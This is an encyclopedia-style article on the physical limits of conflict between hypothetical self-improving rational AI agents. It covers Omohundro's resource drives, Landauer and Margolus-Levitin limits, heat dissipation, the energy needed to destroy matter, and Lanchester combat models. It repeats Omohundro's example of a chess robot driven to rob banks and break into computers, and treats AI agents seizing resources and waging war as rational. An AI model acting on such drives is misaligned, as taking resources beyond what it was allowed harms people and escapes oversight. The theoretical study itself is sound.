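# Physical limits on conflict between rational artificial agents

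## The question and the terms it is put in

The physical limits on conflict between rational artificial agents are what the laws of nature alone, without police, courts or treaties, prevent one such agent from doing to another. The main question is whether the agent with more matter and more usable energy always wins a fight. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher with a doctorate in physics, raised this question in talks in 2009 and 2010 and in a 2014 paper. He tentatively answered no. He thought a large enough advantage would decide the outcome, but that otherwise a weaker agent might hold out for a long time. Nobody has worked out in general how large the advantage has to be.

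The agents considered here are hypothetical. They can redesign themselves, including their bodies, down to the placement of single atoms, and their goals and beliefs, rather than anger or habit, determine how they act in a fight. It may therefore be possible to reason about them using only physics and the theory of choice.

### Agents, matter and free energy

A rational agent is a system that chooses the actions with the highest expected value, given its own goals and beliefs. The idea comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on economic choice in the 1940s. Such an agent has a utility function, which scores possible futures, and a probability distribution, which represents its beliefs about the futures its actions will bring. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, stressed that the two are separate. A rational agent therefore need not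 be decent. A program whose utility function counts won chess games is rational if it does whatever it expects will win the most games.

A physical machine also cannot be fully rational. To find the best action by brute force, an agent would have to weight the utility of every possible sequence of observations by its probability and add up the results, for every course of action open to it. Omohundro's *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and companion posts of February 2013 estimate that this takes on the order of N·Sᴺ·Aᴺ steps, for S possible observations and A possible actions at each of N moments. With ten observations, ten actions and twenty moments, that is 2 × 10⁴¹ steps. Real agents therefore approximate, and more hardware lets them approximate better, so the quality of an agent's decisions depends partly on its resources.

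Matter here means anything an agent can build with, such as processors, sensors, factories, armour and projectiles. Free energy is energy that an agent can still turn into useful work, unlike heat at the temperature of the surroundings. A litre of water just off the boil gives off about 335 kilojoules as it cools in a 20 °C kitchen, but a perfect engine could turn only about 39 kilojoules of that heat into work. Once the water has reached room temperature, the engine could get no work from it, although all the energy is still in the kitchen. A charged battery can deliver nearly all its stored energy as work. An agent that has used up its free energy may be unable to compute, move or repair itself, even if it is surrounded by heat.

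The resource ratio is the attacker's usable matter and free energy divided by the defender's. The required multiple is the smallest ratio at which the stronger side can expect to defeat the weaker. Using one number for both quantities is convenient but sometimes misleading, because an attacker could have ten times the defender's matter but half its free energy. Omohundro mostly wrote of "resources" as though they were a single stock, and he did not specify how much matter counts as equivalent to a given amount of free energy.

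### Why the outcome of a fight matters

In the 2007 talk, Omohundro named space, time, matter and free energy as the four basic resources. He argued that because every action uses them up, an agent with almost any goal does better with more of them. His usual example is a chess robot whose goal does not include acquiring money or computers. Both would help it win, so it has a reason to rob banks and break into other machines. He called such tendencies drives, which he defined as tendencies an agent will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them.

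The "unless" matters because a designer can give an agent goals that limit its resource use or that count other agents' property as worth respecting, and the conclusion then weakens or fails. Omohundro accepted this, though he expected the pressure to remain. An agent that has a use for resources also need not fight for them. Omohundro's list of ways to get what others hold ranges from trade through manipulation and theft to murder, and which of them a selfish agent prefers depends on what it would have to give up for each.

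Two agents who want the same asteroid can bargain over it, and fight if the bargaining fails. Neither has a reason to accept terms worse than it expects from fighting, so the prospect of war affects the bargaining even if no war ever happens. An agent that an attacker could certainly defeat with few resources has to accept whatever terms it is offered, while one that could hold out for a thousand years and use up much of its attacker's resources can reject many offers. This is why Omohundro says that anyone who wants to predict negotiations between rational systems must understand unrestrained military conflict, "because that is the alternative to successful negotiation".

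He named the analysis of such conflict "game-theoretic physics". Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and it needs a list of the moves open to each player. The rulebook supplies this list in chess, but in game-theoretic physics only the laws of physics limit the moves, so a player can do anything physically possible with its matter and energy. Working out who wins therefore requires knowing how an agent's power grows with the matter and free energy it controls. Published limits on computation give part of the answer.

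### The questions of 2009

As early as 2007 Omohundro told an audience that the balance between offence and defence among such systems was a critical question and "only beginning to be understood". Two years later he broke it up. In slides for a talk on 27 January 2009, Omohundro (2009), in *Co-opetition in Biology, Economics, and AI*, asked:

- Does more matter and free energy win?
- Can two entities of different power coexist?
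- Is built-in cooperation necessary?

Omohundro put the same list of questions to another Californian group a month later. The answers are connected. If the agent with more resources always wins, and wins with little loss, a weaker agent lasts only as long as the stronger ones let it, and its safety depends on somebody having built cooperation into their goals. But if the weaker agent can make its own conquest slow or ruinous for the attacker, even selfish neighbours may find it better to leave one another alone, and a mistake in one agent's goals need not be fatal to all the others.

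Omohundro leaned towards coexistence, writing in the abstract of the January talk, *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI* (Omohundro, 2009), that "some range" of weaker entities appears able to live alongside stronger ones. He reasoned that posing a hard problem seems to take far less computation than solving it, so a weak agent might keep a strong one busy. This argument rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most mathematicians believe but none has proved. It also leaves open how wide the range is.

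### Three regimes

By 2013 there was an outline of an answer to these questions. The February 2013 posts draw on the preprint of Omohundro (2013), *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, which the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* published in 2014. In a short passage on the physics of conflict, Omohundro sorted fights into three regimes.

A system with too little matter or free energy can neither defend itself nor attack anyone. This limit depends on absolute size, so a machine that lacks the energy to notice an intruder and react is defenseless whether the intruder is twice as large or a million times as large.

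An attacker will overcome a defender if its resources are a large enough multiple of the defender's, whatever their absolute size. Omohundro's proposed mechanism is that the attacker matches each small subsystem of the defender with a subsystem of its own that has enough resources to overcome it. This explanation is incomplete. Suppose an attacker has five times the defender's resources, and the defender is made of a thousand equal parts. If the attacker spreads its forces evenly, it has the same five-to-one advantage in each of a thousand small fights, so it still has to be shown that this advantage is enough to win them. The argument works if five to one is enough against a small part, or if a single part is below the minimum size for any defence. It also assumes that the attacker can find all thousand parts.

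In the intermediate regime between these two, a defender can survive for long periods against a superior attacker whose resources are not a large enough multiple of the defender's. Omohundro did not specify how long these periods are. This is the most interesting of the three claims and the least supported. He introduced the other two regimes as general features that are easy to understand, but introduced this one with "it appears".

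Omohundro also gave no number for the required multiple. Without one, part of the scheme is true by definition, because a sufficient multiple is whatever multiple suffices. The scheme could still be wrong that some finite multiple always exists, and that it is well above one. If the multiple is 1.1, the intermediate regime is narrow and the agent with the bigger stock wins nearly every time. If it is a thousand, most unequal neighbours are safe from each other, and an enforcer, meaning an agent or coalition that stops those who break the common rules, would need to own almost everything. Omohundro wrote that it would be important to know the multiple, and called for detailed models of how conflicts would go.

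### What the idealisation leaves out

Assuming that only physics limits the players simplifies the question a great deal. The assumption works best if both sides have mature technology, so that a kilogram or a joule provides the same fighting power whoever owns it. Most models of war do not assume this. *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024) simulates civilisations spreading through a galaxy. In its battles, each army shrinks at a rate equal to the size of the enemy force times a coefficient of "fighting effectiveness" that depends on the enemy's technology. Assuming equal maturity makes the two coefficients equal, so only the quantities on each side need to be compared.

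There are reasons to think that old and powerful agents would end up near that point. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that agents have strong reasons to seek self-improvements because these benefit them throughout their future. Physics presumably limits the improvements they can find. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), which discusses nearer-term technologies, notes that when a field approaches its performance ceiling, little technical lead remains to rely on, and safety then depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. But the assumption excludes the period before the ceiling, when a small agent with a better design might beat a large one. Omohundro also made an exception to it for agents whose safety constraints keep them from fully using their resources.

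A further assumption is that known physics is roughly correct and complete. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2014), a set of slides from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, answers "No!" to the question of whether superintelligences will be all-powerful, and gives mathematics, physics and cryptography as the limits. The mathematical limits are secure, but the other two are less so. An undiscovered physical effect could overturn an estimate of what a given mass can do, and the disruption would be greatest if one side found it first. Cryptography mostly rests on problems that nobody has solved efficiently, which is weaker than a proof that nobody can.

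With no outside law, there are no police or other third parties, so two fighting agents need not worry that a neighbour will punish the winner or attack it while it is weak. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), an essay on deterrence between civilisations around different stars, considers such bystanders and also argues that some surprise attack may get through even the most elaborate defences. This helps the weak deter attackers, since they need only be able to threaten damage the attacker would find unacceptable. It also complicates a theory based on resource ratios, because striking first may change the result without changing the ratio.

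Error and unequal knowledge raise similar problems. It is possible to prove properties of a program, but Omohundro pointed out that a physical machine behaves as specified only with some probability, since a cosmic ray can flip a bit of memory. He also pointed out that an adversary will try to push a machine into states its designers did not model. Agents also have to act on estimates of the resource ratio, which may differ from its true value. If a defender has stores the attacker has never seen, both may be rational and each may still expect to win.

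### The thrifty agent and the embattled one

An agent's strength depends on the shape it has given itself as well as on its resources. An agent alone in its region of space has no reason to build itself for war. Omohundro expected such an agent to be slow, and to be compact because signals then have less far to travel. He also expected it to have every atom and bond in a specified place, a style that the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler calls "eutactic".

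*Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), the transcript of a talk Omohundro gave at Stanford, explains how machines can save energy by working slowly. Computation has to produce heat only when it erases information. A machine can run a calculation forwards, copy out the answer and run the calculation backwards to its starting state, which leaves little to erase. Building can save energy in a similar way. Two atoms release energy when they bond, and a machine that lets the bond form gradually can capture and store that energy, much as an electric car recovers energy when it brakes. In principle, the loss can be made arbitrarily small, but the idea is far from a practical design. Drexler, who was at the talk, objected that Omohundro was crediting Drexler's own design for a desktop factory with too much, and that it certainly did not work reversibly.

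Omohundro (2010), in *Complexity, Virtualization, and the Future of Cooperation*, added low redundancy and transparent encodings to the list of economies and closed it with the warning "Very vulnerable in conflict!" A compact body is vulnerable because damage tends to be local, so one blow can destroy it. With few spare copies, whatever the blow destroys is lost. A slow machine reacts late, and an enemy that gains access to transparent encodings can read them.

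An agent in conflict therefore gives up each of these efficiencies. It spreads out, keeps duplicates, and computes and acts fast to outmanoeuvre the other side, which generates more heat. It also makes itself harder to sense, record and predict, so that the enemy needs more resources to do so. Spreading out alone causes long delays. Light crosses a one-metre machine in about three nanoseconds but takes nearly 17 minutes to cross a machine as wide as the Earth's orbit, and no signal can get from one side to the other any sooner.

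Both agents incur this waste as soon as each takes the other seriously as a threat, even before either attacks, and Omohundro counted it as a motive for making peace. The resource ratio is also an incomplete guide to which agent is stronger, because a large agent in its efficient form has to rebuild itself before it can fight well, and rebuilding quickly uses more free energy than rebuilding slowly. A smaller neighbour that is already dispersed and running fast may be stronger for a while.

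## What matter and free energy can buy

Whether the larger of two agents wins depends on what it can do with its extra matter and energy. Omohundro proposed setting upper and lower bounds on this. The upper bounds come from published limits on computation. The lower bounds come from particular designs, because an advanced agent can do at least as well as any design that works. The gap between the bounds is enormous. Both bounds concern thinking and building, but a fight also depends on the energy needed to destroy things.

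### Erasing information

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a machine must release heat when it erases information. If a memory cell is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, a machine that sets it to 0 in either case turns two possible states into one. The basic laws of motion never merge two states in this way, so the lost distinction must end up in the random motion of nearby molecules. This releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. *Thermodynamic Limits of Proof* (2026) gives the figure at 300 K, roughly room temperature, as 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that temperature, one joule could therefore erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, and it could erase more in colder surroundings.

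Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, estimated that conventional computers use around 10⁸ times this minimum energy, and attributed the excess to the need for speed and reliability.

An agent might even get Landauer's heat back. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a single particle in a cylinder. The particle represents 1 in the top half and 0 in the bottom half, so a piston that squeezes it into the bottom half resets the bit to 0. Squeezing the particle takes work. Moving the piston in and back out slowly enough recovers all of that work, but moving it fast loses some permanently. The paper calls this loss entropy production and reports that in modern computers it is far larger than Landauer's minimum.

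In the speculative preprint *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) tries to extend Landauer's bound from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum. The original bound has much firmer support, since experiments on microscopic particles have measured close to kT ln 2 of energy dissipated per bit erased.

### Limits on speed and memory

Energy also limits how fast anything can change. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a quantum system with average energy E needs a time of at least h/(4E) to reach a state fully distinguishable from its present one. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is measured from the system's lowest possible energy.

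The proof starts from the fact that any quantum state is a superposition of components with definite energies Eₙ and weights pₙ that add up to one. After a time t, the overlap between the new and old states is the sum of pₙ·exp(−2πiEₙt/h), and the two states are fully distinguishable when this sum is zero. Margolus and Levitin applied the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x) to each component and summed the results. The overlap can be zero only if 1 − 4Et/h is not positive, so t must be at least h/4E.

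A system that flips back and forth between two states can therefore make up to 4E/h changes a second. One that passes through a long series of different states, as most useful computations do, can make at most half as many. At that lower rate, an extra joule adds at most about 3 × 10³³ operations a second. Real machines will fall short of this limit even in principle. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) shows that a "faithful" state, meaning one that gives some probability to every possible state of the system, can never reach it. A system in thermal equilibrium above absolute zero is in such a state.

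Hans Bremermann had made a rougher estimate in 1962. Dividing a kilogram's rest energy, mc², by h gives 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ changes of state per second, now known as Bremermann's limit. Critics said he had misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time, but the later theorem gives a limit of the same form with a slightly different constant.

Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits the memory of a region of radius R containing energy E to 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, h/2π, and c is the speed of light. A kilogram of matter in a one-litre ball, about 6.2 centimetres in radius, can therefore hold at most 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

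Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applies such limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass-energy went into logic, it could perform 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. This is four times Bremermann's figure because Lloyd used the faster rate, 4E/h. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't change the total, because each one slows down in proportion.

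Lloyd's estimate of the laptop's memory, 2.13 × 10³¹ bits, is far below Bekenstein's bound. He got it by counting the states the laptop could be in if all its matter had turned into radiation. A kilogram would reach Bekenstein's bound only by collapsing into a black hole, which would be so small that it could hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

The laptop would also have trouble acting as a unit. In the time light takes to cross it, each of its bits could flip about ten billion times. An agent that thinks this fast has to leave most decisions to its parts, even if it is only ten centimetres wide.

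### Why no working machine would come close

Lloyd's ultimate laptop is a theoretical limit. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computation. Releasing it would turn the laptop into radiation and plasma at about 5.9 × 10⁸ K, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Nobody knows how to control or program matter in that state.

Errors are another obstacle, because the laptop would have to radiate its faulty bits out through its surface. Lloyd calculated that it would overheat unless fewer than one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even then, it would have to take in free energy and give off heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun. He concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

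Gravity may limit computation further. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues for limits about a thousand times stricter than Lloyd's for parallel operations and a billion times stricter for sequential ones.

Lloyd also estimated the computing power of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains around 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored a bit, and the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons carried out the logic, the kilogram could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Getting data in and out would still be slow. Even a machine with only 10²³ bits would need thousands of years to read its memory once, one bit after another, at 10¹² bits a second.

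### Lower bounds from Drexler's designs

Omohundro took his lower bounds from Drexler's designs for machines with diamond-like parts. In his 2010 slides, the figure for the computer is based on a mechanical processor in a cube 400 nanometres wide, which performs a billion floating-point operations a second (a gigaflop) on 60 nanowatts. Ten billion of these processors fit into a cubic millimetre and weigh about a milligram. Together they perform 10¹⁰ gigaflops, or 10¹⁹ operations a second, and dissipate roughly a kilowatt.

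A kilogram of such cubes would perform 10²⁵ operations a second and give off a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is 15 orders of magnitude higher, and his figure for the ultimate laptop is nearly 26 orders higher. The gap is somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest, because a floating-point operation consists of many elementary ones. Nobody knows where in this range a mature technology would fall. If two agents of equal mass were at opposite ends of it, we could not tell from the ratio of their resources which could think faster.

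Drexler's manufacturing system, as Omohundro describes it, is air-cooled, weighs one kilogram and uses 1.3 kilowatts. Each hour it makes one kilogram of atomically precise product, which takes 4.7 megajoules of energy and costs about a dollar. Nobody has built either machine, so these figures are lower bounds only if the designs would work.

If a one-kilogram factory that makes a kilogram an hour could copy itself and never ran out of raw material, the number of factories could double every hour. After 47 hours, they would need more power than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. By then the agent's growth would depend on how fast it could collect energy, however good its factories were.

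### Why speed costs energy

An agent's stored free energy, measured in joules, is distinct from the rate at which it can use that energy, measured in watts. An agent with a huge store may be unable to use it quickly, and using it quickly usually wastes more of it.

Reversible computing runs a calculation backwards instead of erasing its intermediate results, which saves energy only when it is done slowly. In the model from *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026), a reversible step that lasts τ seconds dissipates β/τ joules, where β depends on the device. Halving the time per step doubles the energy per step. Because the machine also takes twice as many steps per second, its power consumption quadruples.

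Running backwards also takes extra steps. If memory is short, the machine has to recompute some results in order to undo them. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that the schedule that uses the least energy for a long computation repeats a block of reversible steps followed by one erasure. If memory has room for S saved states, each block can advance the computation by at most 2ˢ⁻² stages. With eight saved states, even an infinitely slow machine has to spend energy on an erasure at least once every 64 stages.

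If a machine runs so fast that erasing a result takes less energy than a single reversible step, it uses the least energy by erasing every old result immediately, and spare memory no longer saves any energy. Some devices never reach this point, because speeding up erasure adds at least as much to their energy use as speeding up computation does. On other devices, an attack that forces an agent to speed up can remove the whole benefit of reversibility.

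Condon and colleagues found a similar trade-off in the layout of circuits. Suppose an agent has a thousand sensors, each reporting yes or no, and wants to know whether all of them said yes. It can combine the reports in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten layers of logic. Or it can pass a running answer along a chain of 999 gates. For random inputs, the unrecoverable heat from the paired layout grows in proportion to the number of sensors, while the heat from the chain stays below a fixed amount however many sensors there are. An agent that expects an attack will probably choose the faster, paired layout and accept the extra heat.

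Existing hardware is much further from the ideal. *RENESIS* (2026) describes software for designing circuits that recover energy by changing their voltages gradually. A gate in such a circuit that erases information loses its full switching energy, CV² (where C is its capacitance and V its voltage), which is far more than kT ln 2. Condon and colleagues add that reversible devices are not yet ready for widespread use. It is also still an open question how thermodynamic limits translate into the time a computation needs, according to *Phase transitions in time complexity of Brownian circuits* (2025).

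### Getting rid of heat

An agent that works fast has to dispose of the heat it produces. On a planet it can use air or water, but in space it can only radiate the heat or throw hot material away. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the maximum rate at which a surface can radiate heat as σAT⁴, where A is its area, T is its temperature in kelvin, and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

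Drexler's computer shows how severe this limit is. A cubic millimetre has a surface area of six square millimetres, so it would have to be at about 7,400 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate a kilowatt. Its diamond parts would be destroyed well below that temperature. To stay at 300 K, the computer would need a separate radiator of about 2.2 square metres and a coolant to carry the heat there. Nearly all the bulk of the working system would therefore be cooling equipment that an enemy could shoot at.

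A hotter radiator can be smaller. Doubling its absolute temperature raises its heat output sixteenfold. If the computer runs at the same temperature as the radiator, each erasure then takes twice as much energy, so the agent can perform only eight times as many. The melting point of the radiator's materials limits how hot it can run.

Surface area can limit a large agent before fuel does. Earley considered a machine inside a convex surface of area A and volume V, with a maximum flow of power and heat through each square metre. If the machine erases information as it computes, its sustained speed can grow only in proportion to A. In a large machine, only an outer shell can then compute, and the interior is useful for little except storage. Fins do not help beyond a certain point, because all the heat must pass through the convex surface around them. A reversible machine does better, with a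 speed proportional to √(AV). Only at absolute zero could the speed grow in proportion to V.

Even an agent with unlimited fuel therefore benefits from using energy efficiently. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) points out that devices giving off less heat can sit closer together, which shortens the delays between them. This makes the whole machine faster for many computations in which the parts communicate often.

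These limits apply to sustained effort, and an agent can exceed them for a while by storing heat. A kilogram of ice absorbs 334 kilojoules as it melts, which is the heat Drexler's one-kilowatt computer produces in about five and a half minutes. An agent's supply of cold matter grows with its mass, so a large agent has its full advantage in a short fight but may lose part of it in a long one.

### The energy needed to destroy things

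Moving mass has kinetic energy of ½v² joules per kilogram, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 10 kilometres a second, somewhat faster than a satellite in low orbit, this is 50 megajoules per kilogram, about twelve times the energy of the same mass of TNT. At one per cent of the speed of light, it is 4.5 × 10¹² joules per kilogram, or about a kiloton of TNT. The attacker must supply at least this much energy to launch the projectile, and more if the launcher is inefficient.

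Melting a kilogram of iron from room temperature takes about 1.3 megajoules, and vaporizing it takes more than 8. Diamond has much stronger bonds, so separating a kilogram of it into atoms takes about 60 megajoules. A projectile would need a speed of 11 kilometres a second to carry enough energy to separate its own mass of diamond into atoms, if none were wasted.

The figure of 60 megajoules is about thirteen times the energy Drexler's factory would use to make a kilogram of such material. The setting would be defence-dominant, meaning that attacking would take much more resources than defending, if an attacker had to reduce machinery to atoms, but a machine stops working long before every bond in it breaks. A small hole in a coolant pipe may be enough, and then the resources an attacker needs depend mostly on whether it knows where to aim. The defender can also rebuild only if it still has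 a factory and the time to use it.

Omohundro argued in the 2010 slides that a defender that sees a projectile coming and can respond can catch it and keep both the matter and the free energy, so the attack becomes "a gift". This again depends on rates. To stop a one-kilogram projectile moving at 10 kilometres a second over one kilometre, the defender has to apply a force of 50 kilonewtons, about the weight of five tonnes, for a fifth of a second, while absorbing energy at an average of 250 megawatts. A defender with plenty of empty storage could still fail if it cannot store energy that quickly.

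Gravity adds to the energy needed to destroy very large bodies. For a uniform ball of mass M and radius R, scattering all the matter to infinity takes 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant. For the Earth this is about 2 × 10³² joules, or roughly the Sun's entire output over a week. That is 37 megajoules per kilogram, less than it would take to break the bonds in diamond. The energy per kilogram falls quickly as bodies get smaller, and is about half a joule for a ball of rock two kilometres across. Only agents that occupy something like a planet get much protection from gravity, and an attacker could kill most of them without dispersing the planet.

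### Ten times the resources

Suppose a defender is a solid 1,000-tonne ball, as dense as water, with 10¹³ joules of free energy. The attacker has the same technology, density and shape, but ten times the mass and ten times the free energy, so the resource ratio is ten by either measure.

The defender has a surface of about 484 square metres and can radiate 27 megawatts at 1,000 K. If all its fuel ends up as heat, the fuel lasts 4.2 days at full output. The attacker's diameter is larger by a factor of about 2.15, the cube root of ten, so its surface is larger by a factor of about 4.6. It can radiate 127 megawatts, and its fuel lasts 9.1 days. Ten times the fuel therefore gives the attacker only 4.6 times the power and 2.2 times the endurance.

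| Capacity | Grows with | Attacker's figure relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, spare parts, stored fuel | Mass | 10 |
| Number of projectiles of a given mass and speed | Fuel | 10 |
| Sustained reversible computing (Earley) | √(area × volume) | 6.8 |
| Sustained computing with erasure (Earley) | Surface area | 4.6 |
| Heat radiated at a given temperature | Surface area | 4.6 |
| Speed of one projectile that uses all the fuel | Square root of fuel | 3.2 |
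| Endurance at full heat output | Fuel ÷ surface area | 2.2 |
| Time for a signal to cross the agent | Diameter | 2.2 |

The longer crossing time in the last row is a disadvantage for the attacker because it slows its reactions. The attacker is also a larger target, with 4.6 times the surface area. Some tasks hardly benefit from extra resources. For example, a tenfold increase in computing speed lets an agent search for an encryption key only about three bits longer in the same time.

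The attacker can change shape to recover much of what it loses. If it splits into ten balls, each the size of the defender, it has ten times the defender's surface and can radiate ten times as much heat. The balls have to stay far enough apart not to heat one another, so signals between them take longer. The defender can split as well, and ten smaller balls would give it 2.15 times its original surface. If both sides divide into pieces of the same size, the attacker again has ten times the defender's surface.

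The surface limit therefore handicaps large agents only if they are compact. For two agents with equal technology, the ratio of their resources is a fair guide to how much each can store and how much each can do in a short burst. In a long fight, the ratio is reliable only if both agents can divide into pieces that still work together.

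## How losses accumulate when unequal forces fight

The resource ratio describes two agents before they fight. Once fighting starts, each side reduces the fire it will face later by destroying some of the other's units, so a small early lead can grow. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this process in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) with equations that military analysts still use. The advantage an attacker needs depends heavily on whether each side can see what it is shooting at.

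### When both sides can aim

Suppose x attackers fight y defenders. All units on a side are alike, every unit can see and hit the enemy, and neither side retreats or receives reinforcements. Each defender destroys attackers at a rate of a per hour, and each attacker destroys defenders at a rate of b per hour. The two forces then shrink at the rates

dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −bx.

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = ay/bx, or bx dx = ay dy. Integrating both sides shows that bx² − ay² stays constant throughout the fight. If bx² is greater than ay² at the start, x can never reach zero, so the attackers win. The strength of a force is therefore the effectiveness of its units times the square of their number. Lanchester called this the n-square law.

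If three attackers fight one defender and all are equally effective, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers is 9 − 1 = 8 at the start. It must still be 8 when the defender is gone, so √8, or about 2.83, attackers remain. At the same ratio, 300 units would destroy 100 and have about 283 left. A thousand units would destroy the same 100 and lose only about five.

The figure of 2.83 applies to large forces, because a single machine usually either works or doesn't. If three machines fight one and hits come at random, the lone machine must score the first hit against three opponents, the next against two and the last against one. Its chances are 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2, so it wins one fight in 24. The larger side has about 2.6 machines left on average.

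If each defending unit is k times as effective as an attacking one, a equals kb, and the attackers need x² to be greater than ky², so they must outnumber the defenders by a factor of more than √k. In Lanchester's example, one man with a machine gun does as much damage to a target as sixteen riflemen. By the equations, it takes 250 such gunners to replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen, not the 63 you would get by dividing 1,000 by sixteen. This is because four riflemen can fire at each gunner, so he lasts only a quarter as long as a rifleman would and does the work of four men instead of sixteen.

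An agent that can divide its matter however it likes has no obvious unit to count. *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that the choice of unit doesn't affect who wins, provided that grouping units gives them no special advantage. If we count the defenders in blocks of ten, there are a tenth as many units, but each does ten times the damage and takes ten times as long to destroy. We could therefore measure both forces in kilograms.

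MacKay also notes that if both sides split their forces evenly between two simultaneous battles, the result is the same as in one large battle. This fills part of the gap in Omohundro's argument that an attacker can match each of the defender's subsystems with a stronger one of its own. With aimed fire, an attacker that outnumbers the defender five to one in every small fight wins them all unless the defender's units are at least 25 times as effective as its own.

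### Blind fire and single combat

Numbers help less if a force cannot concentrate its fire. Lanchester gave two examples. In ancient battles, men mostly fought one on one, and the larger army's surplus soldiers had to wait their turn. In long-range shelling, gunners fire into an area where they know the enemy is, without aiming at anyone in particular.

With d duels in progress, the attackers fall at the rate ad and the defenders at the rate bd. With blind fire, a shot is more likely to hit when there are more targets in the area, so both loss rates are proportional to the product xy. In both cases, dividing one rate by the other gives dx/dy = a/b, so bx − ay stays constant. The attackers win if bx is greater than ay. This is the linear law, in which a side's strength is its effectiveness times its number and the required multiple is k.

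The winner's losses differ greatly between the two laws. When 300 attackers fight 100 equally effective defenders, the attackers lose 17 units under the square law and 100 under the linear law. An attacking force of 1,000 would still lose 100 under the linear law. A weak defender that can impose single combat or blind fire can therefore inflict the same losses however large the attacker is, while in open combat it does less damage as the attacker grows. Lanchester drew the same conclusion about tiny forces in the open, but made an exception for a small force that is concealed or "dug in".

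Sometimes one side can choose which law applies. Lanchester imagined 100 machine-gunners facing 1,200 riflemen at long range, where neither side can pick out individuals. Each gunner is worth 16 riflemen, so the gunners are worth 1,600 and will win. But if the riflemen advance until everyone can aim, they win even if they lose half their number on the way. The remaining 600 have a strength of 600², or 360,000, against the gunners' 16 × 100², or 160,000.

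When units are of equal quality, the required multiple is one under both laws. An attacker with one per cent more units would win, although it would lose about 86 per cent of its force under the square law and 99 per cent under the linear law. A weaker defender that uses the same technology and tactics as its attacker would therefore be defeated under either law, so the intermediate regime requires some asymmetry between the two sides.

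### Defenders in hiding

One such asymmetry is that the defenders can see the attackers but the attackers cannot see them. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, modelled fights between a hidden force that aims and an exposed force that fires blindly. His guerrillas were the attackers and the regular troops the defenders. The equations work equally well with the roles reversed, which is how *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) presents them:

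dx/dt = −ay and dy/dt = −bxy.

Here b is the rate at which one attacker, firing blindly, destroys any particular defender. Dividing the equations gives dx/dy = a/(bx), or bx dx = a dy, so bx²/2 − ay stays constant. The attackers win if bx²/2 is greater than ay, that is, if they have more than √(2ay/b) units.

Suppose each attacker's fire clears one cubic kilometre an hour, chosen at random, and 100 defenders are hiding somewhere in 10,000 cubic kilometres. Then b is 10⁻⁴. If each defender destroys one attacker every hundred hours, a is 0.01, and the attackers need more than √20,000, or about 141 units. If the defenders hide in a million cubic kilometres instead, b falls to 10⁻⁶ and the attackers need more than about 1,414 units. The required ratio of attackers to defenders rises from 1.4 to 14 because it grows with the square root of the volume to be searched. A spherical region 4.6 times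 as wide has about a hundred times the volume, so attackers searching it need ten times as many units.

Adding defenders to the same region makes each of them easier to hit. With 400 defenders in the original 10,000 cubic kilometres, the attackers need about 283 units, fewer than the defenders have. The required ratio of attackers to defenders therefore depends on the volume available per defender, and a large hidden force needs a correspondingly large region.

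Hiding also prolongs the fight. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) points out that, in this model, a defeated exposed force disappears in a finite time, but a defeated hidden force shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. The last few defenders are hard to hit because so few targets remain. The table shows how long it takes to reduce 100 defenders to one, using the same rates as before. In the first row, both sides can aim.

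| Situation | Attackers at the start | Hours needed | Attackers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides aim | 200 | 54 | 27 |
| Defenders hidden in 10,000 km³ | 200 | 300 | 58 |
| Defenders hidden in 1,000,000 km³ | 2,000 | 3,000 | 579 |

In the larger region, the attackers have ten times as many units but still need ten times as long, and they have to keep running throughout. The 10,000-tonne attacker in the earlier example had enough fuel for only 9.1 days, or 218 hours, at full heat output.

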